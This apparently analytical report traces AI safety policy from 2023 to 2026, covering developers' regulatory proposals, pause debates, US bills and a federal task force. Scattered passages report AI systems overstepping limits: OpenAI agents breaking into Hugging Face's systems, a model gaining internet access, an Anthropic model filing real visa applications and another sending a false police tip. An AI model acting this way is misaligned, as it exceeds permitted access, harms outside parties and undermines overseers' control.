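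### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, and still wants to build defenses first. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) responded to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shares Andreessen's view that delaying technology is very harmful. But he doubts that people pursuing profit will develop the right technologies, and he thinks AI is a new kind of mind that could overtake people and possibly exterminate them.

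Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, for "defensive acceleration", though the d also stands for decentralized and democratic. It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. His favorite example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it easy to defend, which helped it survive while leaving much of its power with the cantons. Modern equivalents include filtered indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure operating systems. He adds that a more secure internet reduces the need to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker. He therefore sees hardening targets as partly a substitute for policing, while the industry usually asks for both.

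In *d/acc* (2025) he addressed the objection he found most compelling, that superintelligence might be only about six years away and the defenses would come too late. He offered two ways to gain time. The first is legal liability for users, companies that offer AI services, developers, and even the owners of equipment that an AI hacks. The second, for use only if liability isn't enough, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so no country could quietly exempt its own military.

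Buterin regards both as temporary, because he expects whatever takes a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years. Even so, his pause is far more drastic than the disclosure duties in California's law, and it depends on the physical bottleneck that Koonin and the Princeton authors say doesn't exist. Making the victims of hacking liable, as he suggests, would give a rich data center a good reason to improve its security, but a small water utility might go bankrupt before it could afford to.

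### Where they part from the investors

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Andreessen Horowitz that regulators should focus on how people use AI, and they oppose licensing. In 2025 they wrote that the opponents of California's first AI safety bill included self-interested companies, but also scholars who thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority.

*AI as Normal Technology* also supports many policies that the firm does not, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. It suggests taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. It favors having several regulators, perhaps competing with each other, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's wish for Congress to override the states. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, notes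 that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

The 2026 Knight essay adds audits to the measures that both sides of the safety debate can support. It treats voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that, done well, could give defenders more time. Koonin would require developers to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect them in confidence. He also sees merit in letting officials demand fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis. A regulator would learn far more from those records than from the "AI model facts" in the investors' roadmap. But he wants the United States to stay at the frontier as a goal in itself, which is very close to what the industry says.

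None of these writers' published biographies lists a post at a frontier developer or at a firm that invests in one. Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which advocates open-source AI, so he has a tie to one side of the argument over open-weight models. Koonin was once chief scientist at the oil company BP. Buterin funds open-source work on vaccines and air quality through Balvi, which grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021. Biographies don't list every grant, and the proposals themselves are probably better evidence of independence, because an AI company would be unlikely to choose advocates who want to tax it.

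### Why governments haven't paid

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have done little to build resilience. A president can restrict models by acting alone against a handful of companies, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Building resilience requires Congress to appropriate money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to act on the warnings they receive. Narayanan and Kapoor blame decades of added procedures and veto points for making the American government bad at this. Restrictions are also more morally satisfying, since they burden the companies that create the risk. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a new research nonprofit called STABL, still described resilience as the most neglected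 defense.

The explanation is believable, but it weakens the proposal. If the government is too clumsy to coordinate security patches, a strategy built on resilience relies on the kind of work it does badly. Proponents answer that the country will need a competent government for the next technology too, so it may as well start now. They give no budget, don't say who would pay, and count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. The Environmental Protection Agency has already tried and failed to make water utilities adopt basic security measures. A legislature that gave up limits on models in exchange for defenses could easily fail to get the defenses.

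## What the frontier developers have asked governments for, 2023 to 2026

The companies that train frontier models have been much less consistent than Andreessen Horowitz or the Princeton researchers. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to license its models, then asked for relief from state laws, and then endorsed several state laws. Its competitors usually wanted something different at each point. The table shows the main public positions of five large developers.

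| Company | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A licensing agency | Voluntary federal testing and relief from state laws | Mandatory national rules, and state laws until Congress acts |
| Anthropic | Tests before release | Mandatory disclosure | Government power to block releases, and a slower pace |
| Google | Existing regulators, no new AI agency | A federal framework in place of state laws | A standards body whose tests become mandatory |
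| Meta | Support for open models | Open models, with more caution | Signed a voluntary White House accord |
| Microsoft | Licenses for models and data centers | Wider adoption of American AI abroad | Praised Google's plan |

### Licenses, tests or neither

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By the next spring, alarm about AI had reached Congress, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry with rules that were arguably among the strongest upstream measures possible. He proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away", as Arkansas Online reported. He also wanted models tested before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges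 AI regulation in US Senate testimony*.

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, made a similar proposal later that month. Its president, Brad Smith, called for licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. He also proposed a measure on how AI is used, "safety brakes" for AI systems that control infrastructure such as the power grid.

Google disagreed, telling the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it would rather have existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, with advice from a central technical agency, than create a "Department of AI". A banking regulator would oversee AI in lending, for example. This was much closer to use-based regulation. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate that new models should have to pass safety tests before the public could use them, comparing them to cars and airplanes.

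Meta made its best-known statement in July 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta ranked with the best closed ones. He argued that open models are safer because more people can inspect them, and that large institutions with more computing power can keep small attackers in check. He also wanted people to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning whether it helps with harm beyond what a search engine quickly finds. He was fairly candid that giving models away cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Meta didn't sell access to them.

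In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. By then, Llama 4 had disappointed many developers and Meta had set up a new laboratory to catch up. Safety may have motivated the new caution, but a company that hopes to have the best model also has a commercial reason not to release it openly.

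### Relief from the states

By early 2025 the politics had changed. California's governor had vetoed the state's first AI safety bill, but legislators across the country were introducing others. President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The White House then invited proposals for an AI Action Plan.

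In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI proposed that developers voluntarily work with a federal agency that tests models, and that in return the government shield them from state laws on the security of frontier models. The company argued that a large number of state rules would slow American developers and help China. Google also asked for a federal framework to override state laws on frontier models. It said the businesses that build products on a model often understand the risks of a particular use better than the model's developer does. Anthropic mainly asked the government to expand its capacity to test models for national security risks and to tighten export controls on chips.

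When Altman returned to the Senate that May, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," a position Fortune (2025) contrasted with his 2023 testimony. At the same hearing, Smith said the race with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. The models had become considerably more capable since 2023, so Altman's earlier case for licensing had, if anything, become stronger. The new administration and the new Chinese competitor explain the change in position better than any evidence about safety does.

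Anthropic disagreed with its rivals about state regulation. In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, Amodei called it "far too blunt", Semafor reported. He asked instead for a national rule requiring leading companies to disclose their safety policies. After the Senate dropped the moratorium in July, Anthropic published a fuller version of its proposal that exempted smaller developers. Its stance seems to have hurt its relations with the Trump administration. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that the administration saw the company as a drag on its plans, and that Amodei spent a day in December trying to mend relations. Even so, Anthropic was asking for less than it had in 2023, because a disclosure rule lets a company publish poor test results and release the model anyway.

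### What the electrical code requires

OpenAI's restructuring in the fall of 2025 gave its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, access to a great deal of money. The Foundation made resilience one of its main causes. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder who runs the program, explained the reasoning in *Resilience in the age of AI* in 2026. He compares AI to earlier technologies that changed all of society, mainly fire and electricity.

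Zaremba concludes from the history of fire and electricity that "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe." Fire kept people warm but also burned down their cities, and over time societies responded with fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station began lighting part of Manhattan in 1882, there were fires, electrocutions and public panic, and some cities debated giving up on electricity. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing by Underwriters Laboratories and the National Electrical Code came afterward.

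The program has four areas:

- Biology: making it harder for attackers to get expertise, equipment and materials, detecting outbreaks early, and developing protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical treatments that work against many pathogens.
- Cybersecurity: protecting important organizations that can't afford the defenses large companies buy.
- Model safety: making AI systems truthful, reliable and faithful to what people intend.
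- Young people: research on how AI affects them, which should then shape how companies design products and how schools use them.

Cybersecurity was a late addition. Taylor's earlier outline, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, listed only the other three. Zaremba doesn't explain the change, but Anthropic's announcement of Mythos that April is a likely reason.

Some of Zaremba's examples are downstream measures, such as hydrants, which help put out a fire no matter who built the house. Others are upstream rules, or the closest equivalent for buildings. A building code sets requirements for the builder, and an inspector can keep people out until the work passes. A private association writes the National Electrical Code, which becomes law where a state or city adopts it and then binds whoever installs the wiring, before any fire starts. If the analogy were followed through, governments would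 set standards for models and stop the sale of those that fail.

Zaremba doesn't ask for such a law, or for any law. One could defend the omission by noting that the first national electrical code appeared in 1897, fifteen years after Pearl Street opened, when engineers had a good idea of which wiring caused fires. Nobody knows nearly as much about what makes a model dangerous. Electrical codes also deal mostly with accidents, whereas a safeguard against misuse has to hold up against somebody who is trying to break it. But Zaremba's own point about speed counts against waiting. He writes that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, and that AI leaves only years.

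Model safety also fits poorly with resilience as Bernardi and colleagues define it, because their adaptation takes existing models as given. Zaremba worries about models that deceive people, escape their limits or pursue goals of their own. He wants independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy them safely. He recalls that OpenAI's early team thought good outcomes depended mainly on alignment, or getting AI to do what people intend, and says they now see it as one part of what is needed. So the essay offers little support for pursuing resilience instead of attending to how companies build models.

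### Who could stop a release

In June 2026 Anthropic went back to the idea of mandatory tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a law passed in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, because nobody knew what form they would take. He had seen this in Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up most of the effort. He had therefore favored disclosure, which would produce the evidence for better laws later. In his view, Mythos provided that evidence by showing that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security.

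This explains the move from disclosure to testing, but it leaves out that he had already asked for mandatory tests in 2023, before the evidence arrived. Politics may explain why he asked for disclosure in between. He writes that measures such as disclosure laws and export controls "have felt like all that was possible."

Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the first three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

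Amodei wants lighter rules on some uses of AI. For example, he thinks AI-designed medicines will overwhelm drug regulators, and he wants regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some slow experiments. His position is nearly the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's.

Two days after the essay appeared, the government restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because officials had learned of a way around their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter just after 5 p.m. on a Friday requiring approval before any foreigner could use them. Anthropic took both models offline by 10 p.m. and objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a commercial product. Amodei's plan for a power to block models required an outside assessment first and protection against arbitrary decisions. The letter, which was based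 on export controls, offered neither, and this weakens any charge that Anthropic's objection was hypocritical.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an American standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices US stockbrokers under federal oversight. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be running by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

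The plan addresses the investors' objection that a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would eventually cover hobbyists. It would instead define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks, and it would exempt startups and universities whose models fall short of the frontier. But the large developers would pay most of the cost and advise on the first tests, which is how Perault and McCune expect incumbents to shape the rules in their favor. Hassabis answers that the body would later write its own secret tests, which would help if it could hire people as good as those at the companies.

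Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans that the three chief executives had published within five weeks of each other. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Hassabis wanted to begin with voluntary reviews. Altman wanted a US-led international forum, like the agency that inspects nuclear sites, which would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets as leverage. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both praised Hassabis' plan.

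In those same weeks, the US government twice restricted or delayed models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Amodei had published his plan before the first intervention, so neither can explain it, but they may have encouraged the later proposals. By July, companies faced improvised restrictions even without formal rules, and a company in that position may well prefer a predictable regulator, whatever it thinks about the danger. That motive wouldn't make the later proposals insincere.

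### Pacing the frontier

The developers' requests then shifted from testing models to slowing their development. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discussed an essay from Anthropic's research institute that raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in response to signs that AI was speeding up its own development. In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort.

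OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI, which had sought relief from state laws eighteen months earlier, asked Congress on September 9 for mandatory national safety rules and backed four more California bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, admits that the company had previously declined to endorse some of these bills and attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities. Two of the bills deal with outside safety assessors and auditors, and a third with children who use companion chatbots. The fourth would make gene synthesis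 companies follow federal screening standards. The bills therefore include both upstream rules and defenses. Lehane hopes that similar state laws will add up to a baseline that Congress can adopt. He still wants the strictest rules to apply only to a handful of laboratories, and doesn't want them to become a way of restricting open-weight models.

Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could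 greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, though not in a strict order. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states such as China.

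The second step may be illegal because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, even for a good cause. Amodei therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

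On September 18, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in federal court in California. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared, and the plaintiffs say this was part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption. A law binding every developer would avoid both the legal risk of agreeing to slow down and the risk of losing customers by slowing down alone, so developers who sincerely wanted to slow down would have a good reason to want an upstream rule.

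Few people in Washington were willing to grant the antitrust waiver. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law, since they could use the waiver to stifle competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the waiver request "a ruse".

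In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in everyone slowing down together. Amodei's essay partly confirms that Anthropic has this interest, because it presents coordination as a way to gain time without losing commercial advantage. Amodei's offer to admit evaluators is better evidence of good faith, since it applied to Anthropic whether or not anyone else followed.

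At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord produced by the White House, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signers included Meta, which had made the strongest case for open models in 2024.

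OpenAI also began to treat resilience and duties on developers as complements, asking for both in the same document. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to give defenders access to advanced AI and modernize old systems, and to require developers, hosting services, businesses that deploy models and users to secure what they control. The company cites its own agents' attack on Hugging Face as a reason.

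In another incident, within days of the lawsuit, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing certain kinds of training. It described its own changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These are upstream controls, but OpenAI imposed them on itself and can relax them.

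In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) proposed putting such limits into law. The legislation would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. On November 30, Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted the laboratories to agree on those limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Such an agreement could face the same antitrust objection as the agreement alleged in September, unless Congress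 made it law.

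## Governments that preferred enforcement and adoption to rules on models

A year earlier, hardly any government outside the European Union would have considered such a law. During 2025 the United States, Britain, Australia and India all declined to impose new binding duties on frontier model developers. Their officials argued that rules would slow growth or help China, that existing law already covered most harms, and that there was little evidence of danger.

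### Washington steps back

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. The order had used the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. It did not let officials stop a release, so the duty Trump removed was fairly light.

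Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Like Perault, he suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The United States and Britain were the most prominent countries to decline to sign the summit's declaration.

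The AI Action Plan followed in July. Most of its roughly 90 recommendations were meant to speed up the industry, for example through faster permits for data centers and more exports of American AI. Under the plan, agencies would also consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain federal funds. But the plan also included defenses. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center for sharing warnings about AI threats, institutions with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders, and CAISI would test models for national security risks.

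That December, after the Senate had rejected a ten-year block on state AI laws, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. He also ordered the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so he still needed the courts or Congress to block them.

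The White House then asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their protections for children and consumers. The White House's argument for a single national rule on development is good, but it has little bearing on how strict that rule should be.

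The argument about China has a similar gap. Since August 2023, Chinese regulators have required many companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public. This shows that a government can require approval before launch and still have a company like DeepSeek, though it doesn't prove that safety tests would be cheap, because the Chinese checks are largely about political content.

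### Countries with less leverage

Britain's Labour Party had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the plan in the King's Speech of July 2024, but no bill followed. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying it to align with the Trump administration. By June they were discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which pushed the legislation into a later session of Parliament. Meanwhile the government adopted a plan to spread AI through the economy and public services, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

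In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI and considered applying them to general-purpose models. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the proposal. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead.

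Indian officials took much the same view in their November 2025 guidelines. They saw no need yet for a separate AI law, wanted to assess risks based on evidence of harm in India, and said responsible innovation should generally take priority over "cautionary restraint".

These choices are easier to defend in Australia or India than in the United States. The companies with the most capable models are mostly American, and a smaller country that makes demands of them may get their products later. In 2024, Meta withheld a multimodal model from the European Union, citing uncertainty about the rules there. A government with no frontier developers can still regulate the banks and hospitals that use a model. But it depends on another government to make sure the developer tested the model, which the American government was not offering to do in 2025.

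### What they paid for defense

If a government prefers resilience to rules on models, its budget should reflect that. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) handles much of the work on cyber defense. It was one of the five agencies that warned about attacks on industrial controllers in August 2026. CISA had about 3,400 employees when Trump took office and about 2,400 a year later. For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by nearly $500 million, or roughly 17%, to about $2.4 billion. The proposed cut was equivalent to more than $3,000 for each of the country's 152,000 public water systems. A House committee preferred a much smaller cut.

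The administration argued that CISA had strayed from its core mission, especially by working on online misinformation, and some of the lost jobs were probably in such areas. But CISA also stopped funding the main center through which state and local governments share warnings about cyberattacks. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share such warnings lapsed for about six weeks that fall. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) attributes the delay in renewing it for the long term partly to political objections to CISA.

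Screening of DNA orders went no better, though it costs the government very little. A 2024 framework from Biden's White House required federally funded laboratories to buy only from companies that screened their orders and customers. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The deadline passed on August 3 without a new version, eleven days after the Action Plan had called for tougher screening. The old framework bound only buyers with federal money, so private customers could still order from companies that did no screening. The California gene synthesis bill that OpenAI backed relies on the federal standards, so its quality depends on what the federal government writes.

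Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, much more than the up to $10 million that Congress had given its American counterpart in 2024. The institute mostly tests models, which it can do only if the developers give it access. Some of its researchers study societal resilience, including emotional dependence on chatbots and the use of AI in fraud. In 2024 it announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI, with up to £200,000 per project in the first round. The grants can fund a study of how a hospital might withstand an attack, but they don't cover equipment such as new computers for the hospital.

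The British government mostly expects companies to pay for resilience. In November 2025 it introduced a bill to extend cybersecurity duties, which already covered power and water companies, to data centers and firms that manage other companies' computers. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The government proposed these stricter rules for businesses that might be attacked while postponing its rules for a few AI developers.

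Australia's 2025 plan came with A$29.9 million for a new AI safety institute. An earlier budget had given A$586.9 million to the national cybersecurity strategy. The priorities are clearer in India, where the national AI program has ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years, with about 44% for computing power and 0.2% (₹20 crore) for "safe and trusted AI".

None of these figures includes all of a country's security spending, since armies, police forces and private companies have their own budgets. Still, the American government was cutting the kind of capacity at CISA that its own plan relied on.

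### Voluntary tests and a sudden letter

The White House had set out to free AI from government constraints, but in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, it prepared to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

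In early June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to share certain models with the government before release. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, officials contrasted this industry cooperation with what they called Biden's top-down approach. In one respect Trump asked for more than Biden had, because the government can learn more from access to a model than from a developer's own test results. But companies could decline. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who cochairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that they could still release powerful models without meaningful review.

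Within two weeks the government had used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. This is a problem for the argument that existing law is enough, because the law officials used was designed to control what foreigners get and included no procedure for judging whether a model was safe.

The White House tried again in August with a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, negotiated with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. An unpublished framework negotiated with the largest companies is close to what investors such as Andreessen Horowitz had feared from formal regulation.

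### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by companies with over $50 million in revenue. These companies would have to publish a report on each new model and its risks. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger.

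Companies with over $500 million in revenue would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Roll Call describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Every six months, a licensed outside auditor would check whether the company was following the law and taking adequate precautions. The maximum fine would be $1 million per day.

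The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows in a detailed comparison that most of the federal draft came from laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed. The draft's licensing system for auditors was new. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. Large developers would therefore have found much of the draft familiar.

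Trahan's office said the draft's three-year preemption would "federalize" the three states' safety laws, though in the text this is no different from any other preemption. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Future of Privacy Forum's list of what the federal reports would contain doesn't include training data.

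The boundary would have been hard to draw in other cases. A state could still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to children, for example, but perhaps not if the company had to retrain the model to comply. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. The group wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

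Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents the bill as an outgrowth of the June draft. The bill keeps the draft's reports, outside auditors and fines, and the fines apply per violation per day. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce the law, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office. The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Restrepo (2026) notes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the computing threshold would be adjustable by rule. This partly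 answers Appenzeller's complaint that fixed thresholds go out of date.

Senate negotiators went furthest, as they considered a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block releases. Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) that companies would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could have challenged a blocked release in federal court. The proposal would also have overridden state laws on certain risks, such as someone using AI to design a biological weapon.

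Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Stan reported that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had canceled a session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety. By the end of September, Cruz and the Democratic negotiator, Amy Klobuchar, still disagreed, and Cruz said the committee couldn't take up a bill until after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

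| Federal measure | Duties on developers | Effect on state law | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits every six months | Bars laws specifically on model development for three years | Discussion draft, partly succeeded by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Similar reports and audits, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | Overrides new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Referred to two House committees on July 23 |
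| Senate draft (September) | Duty to design against catastrophic risks, and a government power to block releases | Blocks enforcement of laws on certain catastrophic risks | Stalled in late September, before any committee vote |
| Super Intelligence Force (October) | A demand to report incidents, with no new law behind it | None | 120-day review runs to February 12, 2027 |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral in July. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start over.

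All three congressional proposals pair preemption with federal duties, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, considered the moratorium's approach untenable by October because voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation after several incidents in which AI agents went out of control.

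### A task force without a statute

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the task force's other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and the head of the government's personnel office.

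The task force's first case came within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form but had found the real one. The task force responded that developers had to disclose such incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, it asked Michael to build a reporting system and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules.

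The next day, CISA and two other agencies published voluntary practices for handling a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant unrequested actions and breaks through its operator's limits. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Under the practices, developers should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The practices concern how a company trains and tests its models, so they would be upstream rules if mandatory.

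A voluntary system also gives companies a reason to report as little as possible. A frank report helps others avoid the same failure, but as Hoefer notes, it could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. A statute could require reports and limit how courts use them, which the task force can't do on its own.

Even with a mandatory reporting deadline, a report can come late if the company is slow to discover the incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The June draft's 15-day period would have started only when Anthropic discovered the incident, so it would not have shortened the two months before that. Better monitoring would have shortened them, but a regulator would have to require it separately.

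### What Brussels can do

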